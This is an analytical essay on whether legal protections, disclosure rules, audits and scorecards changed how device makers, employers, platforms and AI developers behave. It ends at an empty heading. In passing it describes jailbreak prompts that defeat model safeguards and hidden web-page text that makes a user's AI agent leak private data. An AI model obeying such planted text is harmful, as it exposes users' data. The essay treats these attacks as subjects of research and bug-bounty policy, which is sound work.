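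Some organisations adopted a disclosure policy but still treated researchers who followed it as wrongdoers. In 2018 a researcher found that a York council app for checking bin collection dates exposed other users' personal data, and reported this through the council's published procedure. The council announced a data breach by an unauthorised third party and called the police. The police found no offence, and the council later described the report as "well intentioned".

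### Connected devices before and after a British law

The longest series of figures covers internet-connected consumer devices, such as cameras, door locks and speakers. For *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Usage in Global Consumer IoT in 2025*, Panesar, Neve and colleagues (2026) selected best-selling products from retailers around the world and checked whether each manufacturer gave researchers a way to report a flaw.

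| Year | Manufacturers with a reporting route | What else happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 9.7% | Britain published a voluntary code that included the practice |
| 2019 | 13.3% | |
| 2020 | 18.9% | |
| 2021 | 21.6% | |
| 2022 | 27.1% | Parliament passed the product-security act in December |
| 2023 | 24.0% | The researchers greatly enlarged their sample |
| 2024 | 35.6% | The act's rules took effect in April |
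| 2025 | 40.5% | |

The American copyright exemption already covered consumer devices when the series began, so the series cannot show the exemption's effect. But in 2018, nine in ten manufacturers still gave researchers no way to report vulnerabilities, which suggests that legal protection for researchers had not been enough to make most companies want their reports.

British law requires anyone who makes connected consumer products for sale in Britain to publish a contact for reports of security flaws and to say when the person reporting will receive an acknowledgement and updates. The law does not protect that person from being sued.

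The share of manufacturers with a reporting route rose by about 4.4 percentage points a year from 2018 to 2022 and by about 4.5 from 2022 to 2025, the period in which the law took effect. In 2022 the researchers had projected a figure slightly below 40% for 2025, and adoption ended up almost exactly on that trend. The share rose by 11.6 points in the year the law took effect, but the 2023 figure it rose from was low because of the new sample. This doesn't prove that the law did nothing. Companies had known since 2018 what the government wanted, and some of the earlier growth may have come from companies acting in anticipation of the law.

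The law's influence is easier to see in response timelines, which few companies would have thought to include on their own. The share of manufacturers that had a policy and gave timelines for their response more than doubled between 2023 and 2024, to about 21%, and reached 28% in 2025. Some of the new policies mention the British act by name.

The evidence is less clear on whether firms outside the law's reach followed. American shops provide a rough test, because no general American law requires makers of consumer devices to publish a policy. Between 2024 and 2025, the share of popular manufacturers with a policy rose from 45% to 78% at three American retailers and from 73% to 86% at British shops, but much of the American rise comes from a change in method. In 2025 the researchers checked at most 15 manufacturers per retailer. At Best Buy they found 13 with a policy in both years, but the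 share rose from 57% to 87% because they checked 23 manufacturers in 2024 and only 15 in 2025.

A company that sells in both Britain and the United States can satisfy the British rules with one web page, so a policy found through an American shop may exist only because British law requires it. Measuring spillover would require following manufacturers that never sell in Britain, and Panesar and colleagues did not separate them out.

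Of the 68 manufacturers that entered the sample in 2025, only 16 (24%) had a vulnerability disclosure policy, compared with 43% of the rest. This gap suggests that publishing one has not become a normal part of making a connected device.

Companies also did little beyond what the law required. The share offering bug bounties rose from 8.3% to 9.0%. Many new adopters put their policy in the legal section of their website or on a page that could be found only through a search engine, and Panesar and colleagues ask whether this is box-ticking. Weber, a barbecue maker that seems to have adopted its policy because of the British act, met HackerOne's recommended response times for 33% of reports, and the exercise-bike company Peloton met them for 11%. These numbers may partly reflect difficult reports, but they would still give researchers reason to doubt that their reports were being read.

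### Whether publication speeds repairs

Researchers who report a flaw usually agree to keep it confidential for a fixed period, often 90 days, and then publish it. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) studied whether publication makes companies release a repair, or patch, sooner. It used records from CERT/CC, a centre that passes reports to software companies, and SecurityFocus, a website about security flaws. An earlier version, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (2006), estimated that disclosure made companies 137% more likely to patch and that immediate publication brought the patch forward by almost 29 days.

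For example, if a company has a 1% chance of patching a given flaw on any day, half of its flaws would still be unpatched after 69 days. With an effect of that size, publication would raise the daily chance to 2.37%, and half would still be unpatched after about 29 days.

The raw data seem to show the opposite. The Shape of Code (2016), a blog, plotted how long flaws from 2001 to 2003 went without a patch, and published flaws went unpatched longer than those only the company knew about. Both results can be right, because Arora and colleagues also found that companies patch severe flaws faster. If researchers tend to report the most dangerous flaws privately, the private group will get quicker patches even though publicity speeds up each repair. The 137% estimate therefore depends on how well the study adjusted for severity, and I would not rely on the exact number.

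These figures cover what happened after publication. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, by Arora, Telang and Xu, models the threat of publication. As a simplified example, suppose a company can fix a flaw in 90 days for $1 million or in 45 days for $1.6 million, and a researcher will publish the flaw on day 45. From then until the patch arrives, attacks will cost customers $50,000 a day. If the company bears 20% of those losses through refunds and lost sales, the slower fix saves it $600,000 and loses it $450,000, so it will take the full 90 days. If it bears 30%, it would lose $675,000 by waiting, so the faster fix is cheaper. A deadline therefore does little to speed up a company that bears only a small share of its customers' losses.

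No general American law required software companies to patch within a set time in those years, so the faster patches went beyond legal requirements. They also came before the exemption for device research and the 2022 charging policy. Publicity could evidently put pressure on companies even when the researchers behind it had no legal protection. Protection should matter most where researchers would otherwise be too afraid to set a deadline, but the patching data do not show how often that was the case.

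### Other reasons companies changed

Companies had several reasons to welcome flaw reports that were unrelated to researchers' legal position, including fear of attacks. In October 2016, when the copyright exemption began to cover most consumer devices, criminals used a network of hijacked cameras and routers called Mirai to make many well-known websites unreachable. Any manufacturer that became more careful that winter could have been reacting to either event, and Mirai received much more news coverage.

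Customers also influence whether companies adopt disclosure policies. Panesar and colleagues track 48 makers of connected devices for businesses, which the British consumer rules do not cover, and 44 of them (92%) have a disclosure policy. Corporate buyers often employ security staff who ask about these policies, while consumers rarely ask. The business suppliers may also be larger and better organised, so customer demand may not explain the whole difference between them and consumer manufacturers. Disclosure policies can still become nearly universal without this law, as they have among these suppliers.

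Some of those customers are governments. The Pentagon ran a bug bounty in 2016. The IoT Cybersecurity Improvement Act, a 2020 American law, restricts federal agencies from buying connected devices that do not meet federal security standards, which cover how suppliers handle reports of flaws. A manufacturer that wants federal contracts therefore has a commercial reason to adopt a policy for handling these reports, and will probably use it for all its products.

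Australian rules took effect in March 2026, and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act applies in full from December 2027, after which manufacturers selling in the EU will need a disclosure policy. Some of the policies companies published in 2025 may be preparation for these laws.

Legal protection probably made some research possible, but there is little evidence that it changed companies' norms. Paying for reports of flaws began before the protection existed, and companies selling to businesses adopted policies without a legal duty to do so. Most consumer manufacturers did not respond until a law or a large customer gave them a reason to.

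### Testing AI models without permission

Security researchers can usually buy a device, such as a smart lock, and take it apart at home. But the leading AI models run on the developer's computers, so researchers who test them need an account, which the company can close.

Longpre and colleagues compared the policies of seven AI developers in early 2024. The terms of service generally banned getting around a model's safeguards, even for research. Some developers promised not to sue people who looked for conventional security flaws, but Meta and Anthropic kept sole discretion over who was acting in good faith. OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during what the researchers considered public-interest work. An artist who showed that Midjourney's image generator reproduced existing works repeatedly lost access. This evidence is anecdotal, since the researchers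 withheld most details to protect colleagues. It also leaves out people who never started a project because they feared the consequences.

"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" proposed that AI developers make two promises to researchers. Under a *legal safe harbour*, a developer would not sue researchers who followed its disclosure policy. Under a *technical safe harbour*, it would try not to suspend their accounts, and would offer an appeal if it did. After reading an early draft, OpenAI widened its legal promise to cover academic research on model safety, though no law required it to.

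In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for these protections. Almost a year later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reported that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. Many of these developers had promised at the White House in July 2023 to encourage outsiders to find and report problems.

Supporters also asked for a copyright exemption. The Justice Department and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration both wrote in favour of protecting AI research, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*. The Register of Copyrights recommended against the exemption in October 2024, concluding that the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control of their platforms and not from Section 1201 of the copyright law. The refusal was still partly good news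 for researchers, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, because officials concluded that several common methods do not violate Section 1201, including writing prompts that defeat a model's safeguards and opening a new account after a ban. Researchers may still face claims under the 1986 anti-hacking law or for breach of contract.

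### Why AI flaws are harder to report and repair

A conventional software bug usually appears whenever someone repeats the right steps, but an AI model's answers vary, so a dangerous response may appear in only some attempts. If a prompt produces a dangerous response 10% of the time, a developer who tries it 20 times still has a 12% chance of seeing nothing wrong and rejecting the report.

Repairing an AI system is also less certain than repairing conventional software. A programmer can often find the faulty lines of code, change them and test the result. At a 2024 workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, Rumman Chowdhury, then head of the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, pointed out that it is difficult to identify how an AI system produces a harm, and therefore difficult to prevent it. A developer can block one prompt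 or retrain the model, but a slightly different prompt may still produce the harm. A fixed publication deadline is meant to speed up repair, so the case for one is weaker when a complete repair may not be possible.

It is also unclear who needs to be told about a flaw in an AI model. Nicholas Carlini, then a researcher at Google DeepMind, told the workshop that a flaw can affect the developer and every company that builds products on the model. Carlini had no standard procedure for warning them and said the existing approach was to write a paper and put it online. The same attack may also work on several developers' models, so telling only one developer may leave the others exposed.

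Some security specialists think people exaggerate the differences between AI flaws and software flaws. Casey Ellis, the founder of the bug bounty company Bugcrowd, argued that finding one is much like finding the other. Lauren McIlvenny of Carnegie Mellon said that secure development practices would have prevented about half of the vulnerabilities she had seen in AI systems. Companies could handle those with procedures they already have, but the rest include many of the problems that worry AI safety researchers most, such as a model that gives useful advice on making a weapon.

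In March 2025 Longpre and a larger group of researchers proposed a reporting system in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. Researchers would use a standard form, so that developers could reproduce flaws and sort reports more easily. Developers would accept reports about a wide range of flaws and promise not to punish the people who sent them. New shared infrastructure would pass each report to all the companies it might concern. This infrastructure probably needs the most cooperation, since a developer gains little from paying for a system that warns its competitors.

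### What developers and lawmakers had granted by late 2026

AI developers have adopted parts of this. In March 2026, OpenAI began paying for reports of safety problems that are not security bugs, such as hidden text on a web page that makes a user's AI agent leak private data (OpenAI, 2026). An attack of that kind must work at least half the time to qualify, so one that worked on three users in ten would not, although a criminal could do a lot of damage with it. Flaws outside the listed categories may earn a reward if there are "actionable, discrete remediation steps", which excludes problems that nobody yet knows how to fix.

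The public programme also excludes jailbreaks, the prompts that defeat a model's safeguards. OpenAI pays for some of these in a separate biology programme, but participants must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. There are good reasons not to publish a method for getting weapons advice, but the agreement also removes the threat of publication, which seems to have made software companies act faster.

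HackerOne (2026) introduced a safe harbour for AI research in January. Companies that adopt it agree not to sue researchers, to waive some restrictions in their terms of service, and to support researchers if somebody else brings a claim against them. The announcement doesn't name any company that had adopted it. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal officer, says in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* that the Justice Department's 2022 policy doesn't necessarily cover all AI research. The article also describes Anthropic's policy, under which the company supports researchers' right to publish but asks them to agree on the timing first.

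Companies can change voluntary programmes at any time. SecurityWeek reported in 2026 that Google had paused accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its bounty for open-source software.

Lawmakers have given researchers less protection than developers have. The state frontier AI laws do not protect testing that the developer did not invite. The Copyright Office is considering new exemptions, but they would not take effect until October 2027. The first comments are due on 7 December 2026. Even an exemption for AI research would not stop a developer from closing a researcher's account.

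## What audit and data-access laws for algorithms and platforms produced

Two laws give outsiders more than protection from lawsuits. New York City requires employers to publish bias audits of the software they use to screen job applicants. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to publish yearly audits and give data to researchers.

### Bias audits of hiring software

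Under New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, an employer that uses an automated tool to choose among candidates must hire an independent auditor every year, post the results on its website, and tell candidates about the tool. For each sex and racial group, the auditor calculates an *impact ratio*, which is the share of that group the tool selects divided by the share for the most-selected group. If a tool advances 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, but the law sets no minimum.

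Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked how many employers had posted an audit and a notice. They listed 568 employers, mainly ones that had hired recent Cornell graduates, removed those far from New York, and randomly selected 391 of the remaining 511. In October and November 2023, 155 students spent up to 30 minutes per employer looking for the two documents, as a determined applicant might.

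Only 18 employers (5%) had posted an audit and 13 (3%) a notice. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. The 5% may be slightly high because the original list included some employers that the researchers already knew had published audits. The count of notices may be too low because the students did not apply for jobs and so could not see notices sent only to applicants.

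The 95% of employers without a posted audit did not necessarily break the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. One employer may therefore need an audit while another using the same software does not. Each employer decides for itself whether it is covered, and outsiders have no way to challenge the decision. An employer without a posted audit may also use no such tool, be waiting for an auditor, or be hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", because researchers can count only the employers that comply. Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

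Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that threshold, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then not posted it. One employer took down a report that showed low ratios for two groups. Employers with bad results have good reason not to publish them, because the fine for a single continuing violation cannot exceed about $547,500 a year, while a low published ratio could help someone win a much larger discrimination case. The law was supposed to penalize employers that failed to publish, but that is hard to do when nobody can tell which employers were required to.

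A few companies did more than the law required. Of the 19 audits that the researchers found in the law's first month, five came from software vendors, which the law does not cover. The vendors had a commercial motive because their customers needed audits. One employer posted an audit with a disclaimer that its tool fell outside the law, probably to be safe.

Another employer told the researchers that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York but still used them elsewhere. It changed its conduct only where the law applied, like the cruise company that ran its cleaner ships only in Alaska. Wright and colleagues still think the law is most likely to help by making employers ask whether they need these tools.

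### An agency that waited for complaints

DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a review of the law's first two years by the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies. The review, published in December 2025, found the city's enforcement "ineffective". The city agency in charge relied on complaints, but 75% of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the agency. The staff also found at least 17 possible problems in 32 companies' published audits, where the agency had found only one.

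The law also specifies little about how to do an audit. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the law leaves auditors to decide how to get access to the algorithm and what evidence to collect. Most employers rent their software, so neither they nor their auditors can usually see how it works or what data the vendor trained it on.

Employers therefore faced little risk of punishment in those two years, so the low number of audits is weak evidence about what a well-enforced law would do. Stronger enforcement may soon provide a better test. The agency accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes more aggressive enforcement across the agency's work under a new commissioner. If many more employers now post audits, that will be evidence of compliance with the law rather than of a new norm.

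### Audits of the largest platforms

The strictest parts of the Digital Services Act apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The companies that run them must assess the "systemic risks" of their services, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to children, and have independent auditors check their compliance. The European Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. In August 2026 the Commission brought ChatGPT under these rules as a search engine, according to Peers's *Digital Services Act* (2026), so they now apply to an AI developer's best-known product.

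Companies have less say over whether this law covers them than employers have under New York's law. Stripchat, a pornography site, reported about 31 million users after excluding the 49% of visitors who left after viewing one page. The Commission rejected that exclusion and counted about 62 million. The EU's General Court upheld the Commission's decision in October 2026 (Legal 500, *European General Court Addresses User Calculations Under The Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Commission had removed Stripchat from the list by then, but the ruling confirms that a regulator can overrule a company's own count.

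The audits sometimes find that a platform has not complied. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that FTI Consulting, Pornhub's auditor, rated the site non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. Pornhub still refused to check every visitor's age, arguing that this would threaten adults' privacy and send people to less safe sites. The auditor's verdict was public, but only the Commission could penalise the company.

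Other companies did change their reports. Most of them now compare their child-safety measures with guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, and Snapchat added the recruitment of children into crime to its list of risks. These changes are closer to compliance than to voluntary action, because the guidelines explain how to meet an existing duty. They could also be symbolic, since Scott and Jahangir note that the reports do not address whether users are actually safe. Frequent software changes make checking even harder. *Why Better Platform Data Won't Show Regulators What They Need to See* (Stravato Emes, 2026) reports that TikTok's auditors could not verify whether the company had modified its systems during the audit period.

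### How a researcher asks for internal data

Article 40 of the act gives researchers two routes to data. For posts and other material that the public can already see, they apply directly to the platform, which has had to provide access since 2023. For internal data, such as what the platform showed to particular users or the results of its own experiments, they need approval from a regulator. That procedure began at the end of October 2025. The European Commission's *What is the Digital Services Act (DSA)?* and Matheson's *Article 40(4) Of The Digital Services Act*, a law firm's guide, describe the main steps:

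1. The researcher checks that public data would not be enough.
2. The researcher applies through the Commission's online portal, with a separate application for each platform. The application must show that the researcher belongs to a research institution, has no commercial interests in the work, can keep the data secure, and needs the data to study a systemic risk in the EU.
3. A regulator in the researcher's own country can make an initial assessment and forward the application. The researcher can also apply directly to the regulator in the country where the platform is established.
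4. The regulator in the platform's country makes the decision.
5. If it approves, it sends the platform a formal request for the data. The platform can ask for changes, and the two sides can go to mediation.
6. The platform provides the data. The regulator can end the access later if the researcher no longer meets the conditions.

Ireland's regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, handles most of the large platforms. Its *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025) says the regulator was responsible for 15 of the 25 services then on the list.

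According to the European Commission, regulators had received 49 applications for data access by 19 May 2026. *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reported that none had yet led to access. Regulators had still not approved any by mid-September, according to a talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS, summarised in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026).

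One research team applied for TikTok data on the day the portal opened. The Irish regulator did not decide until 19 February 2026, when it rejected the application on five of seven criteria, according to DSA Observatory's *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026). One reason it gave was that the team had not shown enough independence from commercial interests. Two of the team's members had taken part in a pilot of the procedure, so inexperience probably does not fully explain the rejection.

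*Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) predicted that the first requests would be slow because researchers, regulators and platforms would have different expectations. Researchers also have to request data without knowing exactly what a platform holds. Platforms must publish catalogues of their internal data to help with this, but Weller called the existing ones superficial.

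We can learn a good deal about the procedure from these results, but almost nothing about whether scrutiny changes platforms' conduct. No researcher is known to have used the right to see a platform's internal data, so platforms have not yet had to react to any findings from it. They may have become more careful because they expect requests, but nobody seems to have measured this.

### The decision against X

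The route to public data has produced more conflict, even though the data are less sensitive. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaking the act, including €40 million for obstructing researchers' access. It found that X had accepted only 4.7% of researchers' requests. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) reports that the access X offered matched a commercial package anyone could buy for $5,000 a month. A need to keep the data secret therefore cannot explain why X rejected so many requests.

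The decision also limited the reasons a platform can give for refusing access. X had rejected researchers who could not prove that they would use the data only to study systemic risks. According to *Digital Services Act*, published by the German news site netzpolitik.org, researchers don't have to prove that the data could serve no other purpose. The Commission decided that taking more than two months to handle a request was an unlawful delay, and that platforms may not ban eligible researchers from automatically collecting public posts.

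Researchers have also enforced the right themselves. In February 2026 a Berlin court ordered X to give Democracy Reporting International, a non-profit, free access to public data until the end of June for research on the Hungarian elections. Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering (2026), in *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data*, explain that the group had lost an earlier case about German elections because it waited too long to sue. The court held that researchers can sue in their own country. The EU's courts have not yet settled whether individuals can enforce the act.

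In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to provide free data access, process applications faster and change its terms of service to allow automated collection. *X's Data Access Remedies* (Samuel, 2026) warns that X may only have wanted to avoid daily fines, and X's appeal was still pending. The plan came about three years after the duty began and promises only what the law already required.

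### Whether platforms offered more than they had to

Some platforms used to give researchers data without being legally required to, although Samuel writes that no platform has ever volunteered the access researchers now have. Boutopoulou (2026) recounts in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* that Twitter withdrew its free research access in 2023 and that Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for tracking public posts, in 2024.

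Given the timing, the new law may have crowded out voluntary access. But Twitter began charging other users for data at about the same time, so money probably explains its decision better than the law does. Platforms' reluctance to share data was also one of the reasons for the law, so some tools might have disappeared even without the law.

According to *Beyond Disinformation* (2026), X now gives free research access only where the act requires it and charges everyone else. Bluesky, a network below the EU's user threshold, lets anyone collect its public data. This openness goes beyond what the law requires, but the law's access rules did not cause it.

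The act does not require researchers to live in the EU, but it limits them to studying risks there. A psychologist in London can use it to study French teenagers but not British ones. Meta and TikTok have offered wider access than the act requires. Academics outside the EU could also apply to use Meta's Content Library, which replaced CrowdTangle, and TikTok opened its research tools to American academics in early 2023, before it opened them to Europeans. This is the best evidence that platforms extended access beyond the EU, though TikTok's earlier launch in America suggests that the European law was not its only motive.

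*Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) notes that platforms also decide which kinds of posts and details their research tools include. Stravato Emes cites studies that found these tools left out about half of the content that users saw on Instagram's Explore feed and a quarter of the videos on TikTok's For You feed. Outside the EU, companies provide even this partial access voluntarily, so Meta could close the Content Library to British or American academics as it closed CrowdTangle.

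## Public audits and scorecards of AI companies without a legal right behind them

Most outsiders who assess AI companies have no legal right to see their internal information. They test products that anyone can buy, read what the companies choose to disclose, and publish a score. If this alone made companies take extra precautions, a legal right to scrutinize them would add little.

### Face-analysis software that anyone could test

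In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published Gender Shades, an audit of software that guesses from a photograph whether a person is a man or a woman. They tested products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ on portraits of African and European members of parliament. The software made most of its mistakes on women with darker skin.

Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test and added Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered.

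| Company | Named in the first audit? | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first audit | Error rate for darker-skinned women, follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months of the audit. No general American law limited such errors, so the companies appear to have gone beyond their legal requirements, and the auditors measured the change in the products themselves. But the auditors used the same set of portraits both times, so the companies could have tuned their software to similar faces. Some may also have been working on an update before the audit.

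The results for Amazon and Kairos suggest that spillover was weak. Both sold the same kind of product as the audited companies and could have read the audit and run a similar test, yet their software still failed on between a fifth and a third of darker-skinned women. Employers near a workplace whose violations OSHA had publicised did improve, but unlike Amazon and Kairos, they could have faced an inspection next.

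Two companies are not much evidence, however. Nobody had measured their error rates before, so those rates may once have been even higher. The error rate of IBM's corrected software was also closer to Kairos's than to Microsoft's.

### Promises to the White House

In July 2023, seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including to test models for dangerous abilities and protect them from theft. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple signed in July 2024. The White House did not set up a way to check what the companies did.

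In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues tried to answer that question from public material. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and gave a company a point only if its own documents, published by the end of 2024, showed that it had done what it promised. Two researchers scored every answer separately, agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors. The average company got just over half the points. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%.

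The July 2023 signatories averaged 69.0%, while the September signatories averaged 44.6%. The two-month head start can't explain much of this gap, because both groups had more than 15 months to publish something. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, the scores partly reflect how easy the commitments were for each company to make.

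The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. The average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies got zero, including Meta and every company in the September group. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest, with two points out of three. Some of the companies that got zero hardly develop models, so the commitment made little sense for them. A company with excellent security that published nothing about it would also have got zero.

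Other scores were too high. The average for marking AI-generated sound and images was 92%, largely because companies that made no such models got the points automatically. The study also has no scores from before the commitments, so it cannot show whether signing them changed anything. Anyone judging the White House accord of September 2026 will have the same difficulty unless the companies publish evidence of what they did.

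### Transparency scores that rose and fell

Researchers at Stanford and other universities have published three editions of an index that scores companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they have disclosed. The average score was 37 in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), 58 in the 2024 edition, and 41 in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025). Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) still treated the 2025 edition as the latest in October 2026.

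These averages are not directly comparable from year to year. In 2023 the researchers searched for public information, but in 2024 they asked companies to write their own reports. In 2025 they kept only nine questions unchanged, made several others stricter, and added companies such as xAI and Alibaba. They also prepared six of the 13 reports themselves because those companies had not submitted one.

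Some of the decline was real, though. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but did not name one in 2025. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, stopped disclosing the size of its training data. The number of companies willing to write a report fell from 14 to seven, even though the researchers had approached more companies. One that declined said its team was too busy.

### What a rising score can mean

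A company's score can rise because it changed its conduct, described something it was already doing, or wrote its answers to suit the questions.

Much of the rise in 2024 came from companies describing what they already did. They published new information on an average of 16.6 questions that year. Several explained that they did not use human labour to create training data, for example, or said for the first time how much computing power they had used. These disclosures made the companies more transparent without changing how they built their models.

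The same is probably true of weight security. Wan and colleagues found that eight of 13 companies now described their protections, and they credit the index with prompting some of these disclosures. The companies and scoring rules differ from those in the White House study, so the results are not directly comparable. Companies had only four to six weeks to write their reports, which is enough time to get a disclosure through legal review but hardly enough to rebuild a security programme.

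There is also evidence that companies write their reports to suit the scoring. In 2025 the researchers gave companies sample answers for the first time, and almost every answer from IBM copied the samples' format. IBM's score rose from 64 to 95, the highest in the index's history. Across all 13 companies, reports that companies wrote themselves scored about twice as high as those the researchers prepared.

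Companies that agree to write a report may already be more open than those that don't. Wan and colleagues tested this with six questions about facts that are public by nature, such as whether anyone can download the model. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 4.6 out of six and the others 3.5, a much smaller gap than in the full scores. Writing a report therefore seems to raise a company's score well beyond what its general openness would predict.

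Answers written for a scorecard can still be informative. IBM estimated that its model had cost $10 million to build, a kind of figure most developers keep secret. In the drug industry, three companies rewrote their data-sharing policies after seeing their scores.

There is less evidence that the index changed how companies behave. Some companies set up internal procedures in 2024 for collecting the information, which could have become a lasting habit, but many did not take part the following year. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI finished in the middle of the 2025 ranking. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid ranking very low but gain little from ranking high. The top three companies sell mainly to businesses, which may ask more questions than consumers do about what they are buying.

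### Safety grades while companies weakened their pledges

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers safety practices as well as disclosure. Seven experts grade companies in six areas using evidence the institute collected, and the overall grade is the average of the six. The institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, wants the grades to put reputational pressure on companies.

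In the first edition of the Future of Life Institute's safety assessment of AI companies, in 2024, Anthropic got the highest grade, a C, and Meta failed, according to a forum post titled *Future of Life Institute AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. In the fourth edition, published in July 2026, Anthropic led with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Of the eight companies that were also in the December 2025 edition, only Meta improved its grade, from D to D+, and four got lower grades.

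The last two editions are easier to compare than those of the transparency index, because 35 of the 37 indicators are the same. The two new indicators, on safety incidents and military use, are both in the Current Harms area. Losing a letter grade in that area would lower a company's overall score by about 0.17 on a scale that runs to 4.3. xAI fell from a D, which requires about 1.0, to 0.65, so the new indicators probably don't explain its whole decline. OpenAI's drop from C+ to C may mean very little, since its score of 2.28 is just below the 2.3 needed for a C+.

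Some of the indicators have little to do with how safely a company works. A company gets credit for answering the institute's own survey and for endorsing a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. Five companies answered the survey for the December 2025 edition. In *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, Cumming (2025) called this a win for transparency. Five answered again in 2026, but xAI, which had answered before, did not. Mistral did not answer either, and told AFP that the index did not suit its way of developing models (NDTV, *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*).

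Safety frameworks improved most clearly. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published fuller versions, but the Future of Life Institute notes that they did so as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe. California's requirement to publish a framework was already in force, so much of this improvement was compliance with existing law or early adoption of upcoming rules, and should not be credited to the scorecard.

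Although no law required it, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had each pledged in some form to pause development if their models came close to certain danger levels. The institute's reviewers found that all four had weakened or dropped these pledges, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interpreted this as the voluntary system eroding before governments had replaced it.

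We can't tell whether the companies would have retreated sooner without the index. Pausing is about the most demanding precaution a developer could promise, and the threat of a bad grade was not enough to keep companies committed to it. Anthropic weakened its pledge and still came first with the same grade as before, so the damage to its reputation, at least in the ranking, was small.

### What public material could not settle

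Raji and Buolamwini needed no special access because the fault they were testing for appeared in the product's output. Most of what the later scorecards tried to measure happens inside the company. The Future of Life Institute says it cannot verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It did not grade companies on how well they protect their model weights because companies publish too little about that protection.

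A right to read published documents would not solve this problem, because developers can redact security details from them. The Illinois auditors will see the unredacted files, so even readers of the edited audit report would know that an independent auditor had compared the company's claims with its records.

The institute's reviewers also could not tell who at Google DeepMind can stop a release without its executives' agreement. An Illinois audit should help clarify this, since it covers the authority of senior safety staff. It would help less with the pause pledges, because a company cannot violate a pledge it has already removed from its framework.

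Outsiders know even less about how companies use new models internally before release. OpenAI was the only company to explain how its outside testing related to internal use, and it said the testing finished only after a period of broad use by its staff. Other companies may do the same or worse, and no American frontier AI law gives outsiders the right to inspect them and find out.

No company in the 2025 transparency index disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used to evaluate its model. A model trained on the test questions can look more capable than it is. Checking for overlap would require access to the training data, which none of the new laws gives to the public.

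The EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, and since August 2026 regulators have been able to penalise those that don't. Companies disclosed very little about their data in all three editions of the transparency index, so the next edition could be a useful comparison. Wan and colleagues aligned their questions with the official template for these summaries and expect scores to rise. If scores do rise, companies will only have been complying with the law, though they will have disclosed information that they did not disclose after three rounds of publicity.

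## What AI developers did as scrutiny laws arrived in 2025 and 2026

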